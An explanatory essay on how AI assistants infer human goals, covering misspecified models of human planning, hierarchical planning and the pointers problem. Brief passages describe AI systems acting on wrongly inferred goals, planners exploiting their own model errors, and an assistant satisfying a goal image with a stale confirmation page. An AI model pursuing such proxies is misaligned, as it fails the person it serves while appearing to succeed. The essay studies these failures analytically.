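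Norms can make wrong guesses less harmful. If the assistant must always confirm a purchase, Ruth can correct a mistake about her destination with a click before paying the fare. Norms can also supply assumptions that can't be inferred from her behaviour, such as that a password reset is a nuisance. But one norm for a good assistant is to help people with what they are trying to do, so the assistant still has to work out that Ruth wants a ticket.

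The assistant would also have to decide whether to offer Ruth a password manager. An assistant in an assistance game would have a reason to offer one only if its model of Ruth included forgetting. An assistant that considered her empowerment several months ahead might offer one without knowing where she travels, because she would spend less time locked out of her accounts. A good human assistant would probably offer one too, but would first consider whether Ruth was likely to welcome it.

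## How far a wrong account of human planning distorts the inferred goal

Ruth has been meaning to set up a password manager for months. An assistant that watches her put it off might conclude that she doesn't want one, or that she wants one and procrastinates. The conclusion depends on the assistant's model of her behaviour, and no such model is exactly right. So it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal.

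Steinhardt and Evans describe several cases in which misjudging a single belief can lead an observer to infer a completely wrong goal. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes this person knew the opening hours will rule out that they wanted a drink there, and may conclude that they wanted a walk. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. They may think it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

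An observer can try to estimate beliefs and wants together. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that infers both a person's reward function and their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. Such a method could explain the walk to the café, but only if its list of possible beliefs includes the wrong opening hours.

### Nine days of procrastination

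Steinhardt and Evans also ran a simulation in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward that shrinks slightly each day. An algorithm estimates how much she values the reward from whether she works or waits each day. If Alice were fully rational, she would do the task on the first day or never, but she waits until the last possible day.

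They tried two behavioural models. The first allows only for random mistakes, made at an unknown rate. The second also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give the present much more weight than even the near future. Doing a dull day's work today might seem twice as bad to a hyperbolic discounter as doing it tomorrow, so they always prefer to start tomorrow.

After Alice had waited six days, the first model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the last day, the estimate returned roughly to its starting value, because a high rate of random slips was now the best explanation of everything she had done. The second model never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

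For six days, more data made the first model's answer worse. An assistant that acted on that answer might have deleted the task from Alice's calendar. The sudden rise in the estimated rate of slips was a useful warning that the model was missing something, but it came too late to help her.

### Good predictions from the wrong goal

Checking a model's predictions doesn't reliably expose this kind of mistake. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. Say the task is studying and the goal is passing an exam. The theory that this person enjoys dull work predicts 99 per cent of their days correctly. The theory that they want to pass could predict all 100, but if it wrongly predicts that they will take two days off, its accuracy falls to 98 per cent. An algorithm that selects the more accurate theory would then infer the wrong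 goal.

The difference becomes obvious when circumstances change. If the student could take the exam early, the first theory would predict another month of studying. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to "important" predictions that are closely tied to the reward function. For Ruth, the important prediction is what she does after she signs in. But an observer has to think of both possible goals, a ticket and a new password, to know that this matters.

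People who want to pass an exam probably study differently from people who enjoy studying, but such details may not reveal the right goal. Steinhardt and Evans argued that a correct theory of plans might predict behaviour less well than a cruder one, as happened in language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, but models built around trees predicted the next word less well than n-gram models, which use only the last few words.

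That comparison dates from 2017, and only part of it still holds. The best language models still have no trees built into them, but they predict text far better than n-gram models, partly because they can use information from thousands of words earlier. Training on prediction can also produce useful structure that nobody designed, such as the map and goal compass in the taxi network. So with long enough records, a large network may well predict better by representing people's plans. This makes the comparison a weaker reason to expect the right theory to predict worse, but good predictions still don't guarantee that the network has inferred the right goal.

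### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate studied the problem mathematically. Let g be the person's real planner and f the one that the observer assumes. If the person's true reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under f:

f(R′) = g(R)

Assuming model f when the real process is g is acceptable if the inferred reward R′ is always close enough to the true reward R. Skalse and Abate use two strict standards of closeness. The first requires R and R′ to have the same best policies. The second requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy can't be achieved.

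Skalse and Abate applied these standards to the three most common behavioural models: perfect rationality, softmax and *maximum causal entropy*. The last assumes that people seek reward but also prefer to keep their behaviour as random as they can, which favours plans that don't depend on getting every step right. In their example, a traveller takes a direct train although a route with several changes would be slightly faster, because missing a connection would cause a delay longer than the time saved.

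| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Softmax | Any, if the best actions are always the likeliest and every action is possible | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Softmax can therefore model many kinds of error, but not Ruth's. At the sign-in page, she is most likely to type the wrong password, even though typing the right one would be best.

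None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate prove that a mistake in the discount rate, however small, can cause an error in the inferred goal of at least half the maximum on their scale of distance between reward functions.

Suppose, for example, that an observer thinks each step of waiting multiplies a reward's value to Ruth by 0.98. The observer could then add two terms to her inferred reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts: a bonus of 980 for opening the reset page and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The terms cancel under the observer's assumption, because 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0.

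If Ruth's real discount rate is 0.99, an assistant that plans at that rate gets 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10. If her ticket is worth only 5, the assistant will steer her away from the reset page, and she will never get to York. A more accurate estimate of her rate wouldn't rule this out, because a larger bonus and penalty would produce the same loss.

Mistakes about how the world works also distort the inferred goal. An observer who thinks a typed password works half the time will calculate that a bonus of 1,000 for success and a penalty of 1,000 for failure cancel out on average. If the password actually works 51 per cent of the time, they add up to an average gain of 20 per attempt.

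These are worst cases. Ruth's behaviour is consistent with the huge bonus and penalty, but an algorithm that favoured small or simple rewards would probably never infer them. Skalse and Abate have only preliminary results on restricting the possible reward functions in such ways.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred goal, but their proof applies only to people with very weak preferences, which they acknowledge are unlikely. With β = 2, someone who values a morning train 0.001 more than an afternoon one picks the morning train 50.05 per cent of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.95 per cent of the time. A very slight error in the observed policy could therefore reverse the inferred preference.

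### Conditions that keep the error small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they too began with a worst case. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on an accelerator, they could always construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. However, that person had to differ from the model at exactly the actions in the record, which real people are unlikely to do.

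They then proved a limit on the error under a stronger assumption. If θ stands for the numbers that define the reward function, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the real and assumed policies.

The difference between policies here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the assumed policy predicts the person's actions than their real policy does. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of each action depends on θ. It must be above zero, which roughly means that an action can't become less likely and then more likely again as the reward for something rises.

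Read strictly, this condition fails for Ruth because it has to hold in every situation. On the reset page, she makes the same clicks whatever she wants from her account, so c would be zero there. Hong and colleagues expect weaker conditions to be enough. They also warn that someone who relied on the limit where it doesn't apply could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it.

The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With two possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, the formula allows a difference between policies of up to 200. A model that gave a one-in-a-million chance to each action Ruth was certain to take would differ from her policy by only about 14.

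The errors were much smaller in their experiments. They simulated agents that were short-sighted, underestimated the chance of slipping or were still learning a task. The agents moved through small grids or landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. Errors in the inferred goal grew gradually as the agents departed from the assumed model.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, treated it as the true human policy and inferred the position of the landing pad from its behaviour. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect piloting towards the imitation, the error in the inferred position fell. This is good evidence because the researchers knew the pad's true position, but that position was the only number they had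 to infer.

Skalse and Abate criticise this work for assuming that exactly one reward function fits the data best. That assumption largely explains why the two sets of results look so different. It excludes cancelling bonuses and penalties, and a reward function with one unknown number cannot include them. Small errors in the model are probably safe when an observer already knows most of what a person wants and has to fill in one detail, but they are much more dangerous when the observer has to work out the whole reward function.

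Newer results also give limits under particular conditions:

- *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which agrees with Skalse and Abate. It covers other mistakes too, if a reward function close to the true one would explain the behaviour. Ruth's forgetting doesn't meet that condition, because the reward function that best explains it is one that values resets.
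- *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) concerns people who compare outcomes when the system can't see the full state of the world. The part of the error caused by wrong estimates of that state shrinks roughly with the square root of the mistake in them, so cutting the mistake to a quarter halves this part.
- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the error in the reward into two parts, one from estimating the person's policy and one from estimating the values of actions. Better estimates of both therefore guarantee a better reward, provided that the data cover enough situations.

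### Learning the biases from data

Researchers can try to learn a better model of human planning rather than accept a wrong one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes in a maze and its rewards and outputs a policy. They then worked backward from the demonstrator's behavior to find the rewards that would make the network behave the same way.

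Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's way of planning and their rewards can't both be inferred from behavior without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues made two. First, the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar mazes. Second, either the researchers know the rewards in some of the mazes or the demonstrator plans fairly well. When they knew some of the rewards, they trained the planner on those 7,000 mazes. When they instead assumed that the demonstrator plans fairly well, they trained the planner to plan perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

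They tested the methods on 12 simulated demonstrators, including short-sighted, overconfident and procrastinating ones, half of which also made random errors. To score an inferred reward function, they planned perfectly with it and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also checked how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after they had rearranged the walls. All figures are percentages:

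| Method | True reward, all 12 | True reward, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network, assumes softmax | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Learns planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Learns both, starting from good planning | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Learns both, with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
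| Exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

The last two rows show the 99-day problem in an experiment. The method with no helpful start predicted moves best but learned almost nothing about the rewards. The exact calculation predicted moves worst, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it recovered the rewards almost perfectly.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helps, but that a network's imprecise planning outweighs the gain. This is true for the perfect planner, but on average both learning methods beat the exact calculation, which did very badly with some of the demonstrators that made random errors. More accurate planning networks might therefore make learning the biases practical.

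It would still be hard to apply to Ruth. No one has thousands of records of her with her goals labelled, and she may plan a train journey very differently from her finances. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, even when the behaviour is far from optimal, but it still needs labelled examples.

### Building in known biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) wrote biases into the planner by hand, each time changing one part of the standard calculation of an action's value. For example, making future rewards count for less produces short-sightedness, and raising the probability of good outcomes produces optimism. They then simulated people with each bias and measured how much probability an observer gave to the true reward function.

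When the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its first guess. In many cases it did much better when it modelled the right type of bias, even if it misjudged the strength. Modelling one form of short-sightedness when the person had another also helped.

Biased people can reveal more about their goals than rational ones. In a driving simulation, an observer had to infer which of four reward functions a driver was following. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the observer typically gave the true one a probability of about 25 per cent, the same as guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the typical probability rose to about 50 per cent.

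Ruth's bad memory could be informative in the same way. Someone with a password manager can sign in with one click even if they barely want the ticket. Ruth goes through a password reset, which suggests that the trip is worth at least that much trouble to her. But only an observer that knows she has forgotten her password can conclude this.

### Options the person never considered

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they haven't noticed a cheaper, larger one. An observer who assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

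Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of this mistake in small grids containing lava. They measured regret, the reward lost because the observer had the wrong list of options. Average regret was close to zero when the best option was on both the person's list and the observer's. When only the observer's list had it, average regret was 0.23 if that list also included everything the person had considered, and 2.06 if it left some of those options out. A few disastrous cases account for much of the 2.06 average, and typical regret was zero for every version.

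The severe errors in the inferred goal happened when the person chose the worst of the options the observer thought were available. In one case, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The observer thought the person could also have taken several better routes, so it inferred that the person wanted to walk through lava.

The observer could misread Ruth in the same way if it thinks she has noticed the guest checkout. If its list of her options contains only the guest checkout and the reset, she seems to have chosen the more tedious one on purpose. If the list also includes phoning the helpline and waiting 40 minutes, her choice is at least some evidence that she dislikes delay. Freedman and colleagues suggest that listing too many options is usually a safer mistake than listing too few.

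### An experiment that would settle the question

Most of these tests used simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers can't check a real person's reward function directly. The most useful experiment would therefore give real people goals that the researchers know and that have many parts, unlike the single number in Lunar Lander.

Researchers could build a mock railway site and pay several hundred volunteers according to private instructions. One volunteer might earn most for a cheap ticket, another for an early arrival and a third for a new password. Each set of instructions would weight price, time, comfort and effort differently. Separately, half the volunteers would get a password that is easy to remember, and the other half would get one that is easy to forget.

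The researchers would then fit a series of behavioural models to the logs, from plain softmax to one that includes forgetting, and compare how accurately each model predicts behaviour with how accurately it infers goals. If the inferred goals improve steadily as the predictions do, Hong and colleagues' optimism would be justified for tasks like this. If the goals stay wrong until a model includes forgetting, identifying the type of bias matters more than general predictive accuracy. If models that predict equally well infer very different goals, Skalse and Abate's worst cases are a practical problem too.

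Only watching the volunteers might not be enough. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in another where the rewards have a different scale. The researchers should therefore also change the site for some volunteers, for instance by signing them in automatically and recording who still opens the reset page. Finally, they could have an assistant act on each inferred goal after the site switches to texted codes, and use the volunteers' earnings to measure how much the remaining errors cost them.

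Researchers can't use payment to establish the right answer for goals that people already have. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed. A model could predict his behavior in every situation, and the inference that he values smoking could still be wrong. One possible reference they mention is the choices people make after thinking for a long time, consulting experts or trying out the options. For Ruth, researchers could install a password manager for a month and then ask whether she wants to keep it.

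## Whether a plan made of abstract steps can be carried out

Even if an assistant knows that Ruth wants a ticket to York, it still has to find the clicks and key presses that will get her one. It can't try every sequence, because if there are 50 possible inputs at each moment and the purchase takes 100 of them, there are 50<sup>100</sup> sequences, or about 10<sup>170</sup>. Bigger projects have far more. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a doctoral thesis, points out that earning a PhD may take millions of actions, if reading a word or striking a key counts as one action. Each key press itself takes several muscle movements.

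Dividing the job into parts makes the search much smaller. If the assistant could split the purchase into 50 independent parts of two inputs each, it would have to consider only 50 × 50<sup>2</sup> = 125,000 short sequences, in addition to choosing the parts. Doubling the length of the job would then roughly double the work, whereas without the parts it would square the number of sequences. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that planning at several levels can reduce the search in this way, but only under assumptions that are hard to guarantee. The main danger is that a planner chooses a sensible series of steps that no key presses can carry out.

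### Abstract states and refinement

*State abstraction* means treating many detailed states as one. "Signed in" covers many states of Ruth's laptop, which differ in open tabs, window sizes and unread messages. An abstract step leads from one abstract state to another, as paying leads from "train chosen" to "ticket bought". *Refinement* replaces an abstract step with more concrete steps that achieve it. A planner repeats this until only clicks and key presses are left.

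*Hierarchical Control*, a section of an AI textbook, describes a delivery robot with three layers. The top layer has a list of named places, the middle layer has coordinates and avoids obstacles, and the bottom layer steers. The top layer has no information about the obstacles and only waits for a signal that the robot has either arrived or run out of time. In the book's code, the top layer picks the next place in either case, so a robot that never reached the storeroom would carry on with the rest of its plan.

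*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) introduced ABSTRIPS, an early planner of this kind. It forms its abstract levels by leaving out some of the conditions an action needs. It finds a plan that ignores those conditions, then brings them back level by level and inserts steps to satisfy them.

### Good plans with no concrete version

*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes how planning would work with the ideal set of abstraction levels. If a problem has any concrete solution, the planner can turn every abstract plan for it into a concrete one without changing the plan at higher levels, so it can safely commit to the first abstract plan it finds.

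Suppose the assistant plans for Ruth to sign in, choose the 10:15 and pay by card, but the plan doesn't account for her bank having locked her card. If she can unlock it in the bank's app, the assistant can add that step before the payment and the plan still works. But if the bank unlocks cards only by phone, and its lines open after the 10:15 has left, no added steps will make the plan work. A concrete solution still exists, because Ruth has a gift voucher that would cover the fare. To find it, the assistant has to return to the abstract plan and choose a different way to pay. Its levels of abstraction therefore lack the downward refinement property.

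Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, say that in practice planners can rarely turn every abstract plan into a concrete one. In experiments with ABSTRIPS and a similar planner, abstraction saved effort only when most abstract plans had a concrete version. When fewer did, abstraction sometimes made planning slower, because the planner kept working out details for plans that it then had to abandon.

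They analysed the problem by giving each plan a fixed, independent probability p of having a workable version at the next level down. Suppose there are three candidate versions at each level. The probability that a plan comes to a dead end within i levels, F<sub>i</sub>, follows from the probability for one level fewer:

F<sub>i</sub> = (1 − p + p × F<sub>i−1</sub>)<sup>3</sup>, starting from F<sub>0</sub> = 0

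About 20 per cent of plans reach a dead end within three levels when p = 0.5, compared with 63 per cent when p = 0.3.

Parts that affect each other also reduce the saving. If two of the two-input parts in Ruth's purchase interact, the assistant has to plan all four inputs together, which means considering 6.25 million sequences instead of 5,000.

One fix is to move the state of Ruth's card to the top level, so that the assistant checks it before choosing how to pay. This requires someone to know that the card matters, and moving every such condition up would make the top level as complicated as the bottom one. Bacchus and Yang's program Highpoint tests an automatically generated set of levels and uses the results to improve those levels.

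### Bounding what an abstract step can achieve

A planner can also avoid dead ends if it knows what each abstract step can achieve before it works out the details. Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, develop a method of this kind, which they credit to Marthi and colleagues. It works like this:

1. Treat each abstract step as the set of all concrete ways to do it. "Pay by card" is every series of inputs that completes a card payment.
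2. Put two bounds on the cost of the step from the current state. No way of doing the step costs less than the lower bound, and at least one way costs no more than the upper bound. An infinite lower bound means that the step is impossible, and a finite upper bound means that it is possible.
3. Add up the bounds of successive steps to get bounds for the whole plan.
4. Discard any plan whose lower bound is higher than another plan's upper bound. Refine a step in one of the remaining plans, recalculate and repeat.

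Here are three plans for Ruth, with invented times in minutes:

| Plan | Lower bound | Upper bound | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the password, pay by card | 3 + 1 = 4 | Infinite, because the card may be locked | Refines it by checking the card |
| Guest checkout, pay by voucher | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 | Keeps it, because it will work |
| Phone the helpline, pay by voucher | 40 + 2 = 42 | 60 + 3 = 63 | Discards it, because 42 is more than 8 |

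Before choosing any key presses, the assistant has established that the voucher plan will work. If it finds that the card is locked and she can't unlock it in time, the lower bound for the card plan becomes infinite and the assistant discards that plan too.

Vega-Brown and Roy prove that this process never loses the best plan if the refinements of each step cover every concrete way of doing it and the bounds are correct. They tested the method on problems that include a robot crossing a floor where doors open only when it presses the right switches. The method found near-optimal routes in problems with 10<sup>13</sup> states.

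Researchers call the approach *angelic semantics* because it assumes that whoever carries out the plan will pick a helpful way to do each step. That assumption is risky with Ruth. Typing the right eleven characters is one way to sign in, so a careless description would put an upper bound of a few seconds on signing in from memory, but she can't choose to remember her password. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now* cites a version by Goldman that would suit Ruth better, because it lets the planner choose how each step is done while planning but assumes the worst during execution.

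### Learning which conditions matter

The bounds have to come from someone who understands the problem well enough to know that a card can be locked. Alternatively, the system can learn such conditions from its own attempts. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, start with an agent that already has some skills, such as opening a door. They show that symbols for the conditions in which each skill works and for its effects are necessary and sufficient for planning with those skills.

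In outline, the agent builds and uses the symbols as follows:

1. It tries each skill in many states and records whether the skill worked and what state came next.
2. From these records, it learns the set of states in which each skill works and the set of states that the skill can produce. Each set gets a symbol.
3. To check a plan, it asks whether the current state is in the first skill's working set. It then asks whether every state that skill could produce is in the next skill's working set, and so on to the goal.

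*From Skills to Symbols* (2018) gives the full mathematical treatment, in which checking a plan comes down to operations on sets.

For Ruth, "pay by card" would sometimes work and sometimes fail on payment pages that look identical. To plan reliably, the agent would need a symbol that separates the two cases, naturally one for whether the card is unlocked. It could learn this symbol without anyone specifying it in advance, but it would need to see the state of the card and to have tried paying in both cases. Repeated failed payments are a bad way to learn, since they could cause a bank to lock the card.

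The symbols also apply only to the task on which the agent learned them, which *Learning Portable Representations* describes as a major shortcoming of the method. An agent that learned its symbols on the railway's site might have to start again on the bank's.

Real skills sometimes fail, so *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2015) replaces the sets with probability distributions. The agent can then calculate how likely a whole plan is to succeed. If a plan has five steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the whole plan succeeds about 59 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). If the steps aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two steps ever fail together, to 90 per cent, if all five always fail together.

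Retrying helps a lot when failures are independent. With one retry per step, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan succeeds 95 per cent of the time. But Ruth's second attempt at her password fails for the same reason as her first, so she needs another method.

### Planning the details only when they matter

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez deal with uncertainty by putting off most of the planning. Their robot makes a short abstract plan, commits to it and works out only the first step in detail. It carries out that step, looks at the result and plans the next one. They call this planning "in the now". Steiner's context agents also plan in detail only as far as the next real action, but they start again from the top after each one.

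In one simulation, the robot's top-level plan has two steps, washing an object and putting it in a storeroom. To wash the object, the robot has to pick it up, but two others are in the way, so it moves them first. It doesn't plan the route to the storeroom until the object is clean. It then finds a fourth object in the way, puts the clean one down, moves the obstacle and picks the clean one up again.

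This took 14 separate plans, none longer than four steps, and 13 actions in the simulated world. Cleaning and tidying a six-room house took 169 plans of at most seven steps, and 65 actions. Search effort grows exponentially with plan length, so making many short plans is much easier than making one long one. A later version, in *Integrated robot task and motion planning in the now*, solved simulated kitchen tasks that took about 100 pick-up and put-down actions.

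The robot may carry out an early step in a way that spoils a later one. Suppose the railway's site holds a seat for ten minutes, and Ruth's assistant reserves one before discovering that unlocking her card takes twenty. The reservation expires and the assistant has to make another, which wastes time but does no lasting harm.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez prove that a robot using their method will eventually reach any reachable goal in a finite world if it has a correct description of its actions and can undo whatever it does. Buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day can't be undone, so the proof doesn't cover it. An assistant could therefore postpone the details of steps that Ruth can undo, but it should check the whole plan before it pays.

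### Hierarchies that learn from video

In most of the work above, people wrote the abstract steps or supplied the skills. Newer systems learn the levels from recordings. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, which compresses each camera image into a set of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. One model predicts the effects of small movements, and another predicts the effects of *macro-actions*, each of which summarises a series of movements.

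The planner receives a picture of the goal. It searches for macro-actions whose predicted result matches the picture, takes the first predicted state as a subgoal and searches for small movements that reach it. It replans as new images arrive. The researchers trained the models for a real robot arm on about 130 hours of recordings. They also tested HWM in simulation, on pushing a T-shaped block into position and on finding a way through unfamiliar mazes. These are the percentages of successful attempts, compared with a flat planner, which has only one level:

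| Task | Flat | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm: pick up and place a cup | 0 | 70 |
| Real arm: pick up and place a box | 0 | 60 |
| Real arm: open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
| Simulation: push a block, goal 75 steps away | 17 | 61 |
| Simulation: hardest mazes | 44 | 83 |

There were 50 attempts for each object and 35 for the drawers. The flat planner fails because it selects actions to make the scene look more like the goal picture, but the arm has to move away from its final position to reach the cup. Ruth's password reset is the same kind of detour, since it takes her off the railway's site.

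When the researchers gave the flat planner a picture of the arm grasping the object as a subgoal, it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with both objects. It could already predict the movements well enough and lacked only the intermediate goal. A larger flat model did no better at pushing the block, so HWM's advantage doesn't come just from its size.

HWM had a problem like Ruth's locked card when the researchers used more than four numbers to describe a macro-action. The high-level planner still made valid plans, but it sometimes chose subgoals that the low-level planner couldn't reach. With fewer than four, the high-level plans themselves failed.

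### Planners that exploit a model's mistakes

Searching for the best plan also tends to find the plan that the model overrates most. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all equally good, with a true value of 0.50. Its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the winner looks like

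0.50 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.75.

The winning plan is still worth 0.50. Searching 10,000 plans would raise the winner's estimated value to 0.89 without improving the plan itself. This does harm when plans differ in quality and the model is less accurate about some of them, because the search then favours the plans with the largest errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the result "hallucinated planning" and describes it as the main way long-range planning with such models fails.

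Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a clear case. They took a small flat planner, left it unchanged and added a high level like HWM's. They tested it on pushing the T-shaped block, with these success rates in per cent:

| Steps to the goal | Flat | Two levels, free search | Two levels, search near training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94.0 | 89.3 | – |
| 50 | 52.7 | 38.7 | 64.0 |
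| 75 | 18.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |

With free search, the extra level made results worse at every distance. When the researchers gave the low level subgoals from real recordings, it succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time at 50 steps, so the low level was not the main problem.

The high-level search chose macro-actions for which the model's predictions were wrong. Given actions from the recordings, the model predicted the final state with an error of 0.216. Given the actions that the search chose, it predicted a final state only 0.011 from the goal. But the first subgoal in that plan was 0.347 from the state in the recording, while the one predicted from the recorded actions was 0.081 away. Pictures of the plan's subgoals were blurred and didn't match any position that the block could easily reach.

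Caselli and colleagues therefore restricted the search to small variations on macro-actions from the training data, which produced the last column of the table. At 50 steps, this restriction alone raised success to 48.7 per cent. Following the first set of subgoals to the end, instead of choosing new ones along the way, raised it further to 64.0 per cent. But at 75 steps, following the first set lowered success from 32.7 to 22.0 per cent, probably because errors had more time to build up.

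These figures use the best settings found for each method and distance, so they are all probably slightly too high. HWM's search had a similar restriction from the start, which may help explain its better results, although it also used a larger model. For Ruth's assistant, the equivalent would be preferring routes through the site that people have used before. That is a sensible precaution, but it would make the assistant slow to find a new page such as the guest checkout.

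### Whether people would recognise the abstract states

HWM uses the same kind of description at both levels. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) designed *H-JEPA* so that each level learns its own description, and each step covers twice as much time as a step on the level below. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using 50 tasks and three separately trained copies of each model. The robot reached its goal in 18 per cent of attempts with one level, 39 per cent with two, 73 per cent with three and 63 per cent with four. When three levels shared one description, the robot succeeded only a little over half as often as when each level had its own, so the more abstract descriptions helped.

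To find out what each level represented, the researchers trained small networks to recover the robot's position in the maze and the pose of its legs. The networks could recover position at every level, but leg pose became harder to recover at higher levels. Each level learns to predict its own future states, and the legs swing too quickly to predict far ahead. Most people also describe a journey by places and leave out the leg movements.

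The block-pushing and cube-moving tasks produced little abstraction of this kind. The fastest-changing parts of the scene changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, so the higher levels had no clear group of fast details to drop. But in its robot tasks, HWM's predictions often preserved events that people have names for, such as the gripper touching an object, even when the pictures were blurred.

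The slow and predictable features of a scene are not always the ones that matter for planning. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on videos of real robots in many different rooms, it represented the room but not the arm, and planning failed completely. They fixed this by also training the network to infer which action had led from one state to the next.

A system trained on Ruth's screen could make the same mistake. Her desktop wallpaper rarely changes, while one click can sign her out. The extra training would probably help with signing in, because her clicks affect it directly. It would help less with her locked card, which looks no different until a payment fails.

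The tests on the maze robot also checked only for facts the researchers had already thought of. They show that a higher level contains the robot's position, but not that the level divides the world up as a person would. Matching these states to people's own concepts is a separate problem, and Zhang and colleagues leave connecting the states to language for future work. For now, their system takes its goals as pictures, so to ask for a ticket to York, Ruth would have to show it the confirmation page for a booking she hasn't made yet.

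## Whether a concept in a system's world model means what the person means

A planner that aims for a picture of the confirmation page succeeds by its own measure when the screen matches the picture. A saved copy of last month's confirmation would match almost as well, and opening it takes a couple of clicks. But Ruth wants a ticket that will get her onto the train. So a plan can work at every level and still fail her, because the variable it changes in the system's model doesn't match the one she cares about in her own model.

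### The pointers problem

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth described the general difficulty in a 2020 blog post, *The Pointers Problem*. People want things that they describe with latent variables in their own models of the world, and someone has to work out what those variables refer to, if they refer to anything. The argument doesn't depend on biases or forgetting, because Wentworth assumes a person who reasons perfectly from the evidence. Applied to Ruth's ticket, it goes like this:

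1. Ruth wants to have a valid ticket, and a screen that merely says she has one won't do.
2. She can't observe whether a ticket is valid. She infers it from the confirmation page, so validity is a latent variable in her model.
3. Her choices depend on her estimate of that variable, but what she wants depends on its true value. A convincing fake would satisfy her without giving her what she wanted.
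4. In her model, a ticket is one thing that she either has or doesn't have. The railway's computers contain no such thing. They hold a payment, a booking record and a barcode, and each can exist without the others.
5. An assistant that models those three records predicts events better than Ruth does, but its model has no variable for "ticket". If it adopts her model, its predictions get worse. If it keeps its own, her goal is undefined.

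Usually all three records appear together, so nobody notices the problem. But suppose the payment goes through and the barcode opens the gate, even though the booking record was never saved. Ruth may have no opinion on whether that counts as having a ticket.

Wentworth's own examples are more extreme. In one, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include a news report of mass graves, but misses killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocide to go unreported. In another example, someone wants ghosts to be happy, although ghosts don't exist.

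Steinhardt and Evans worry that designers will give an AI the wrong model of a person. Wentworth thinks the problem is more fundamental, because designers can improve the AI's model but can't choose the person's own model. Behaviour also doesn't reveal everything people value. Ruth may care about the happiness of people she will never meet, but if none of her choices affect them, her choices can't show that she cares.

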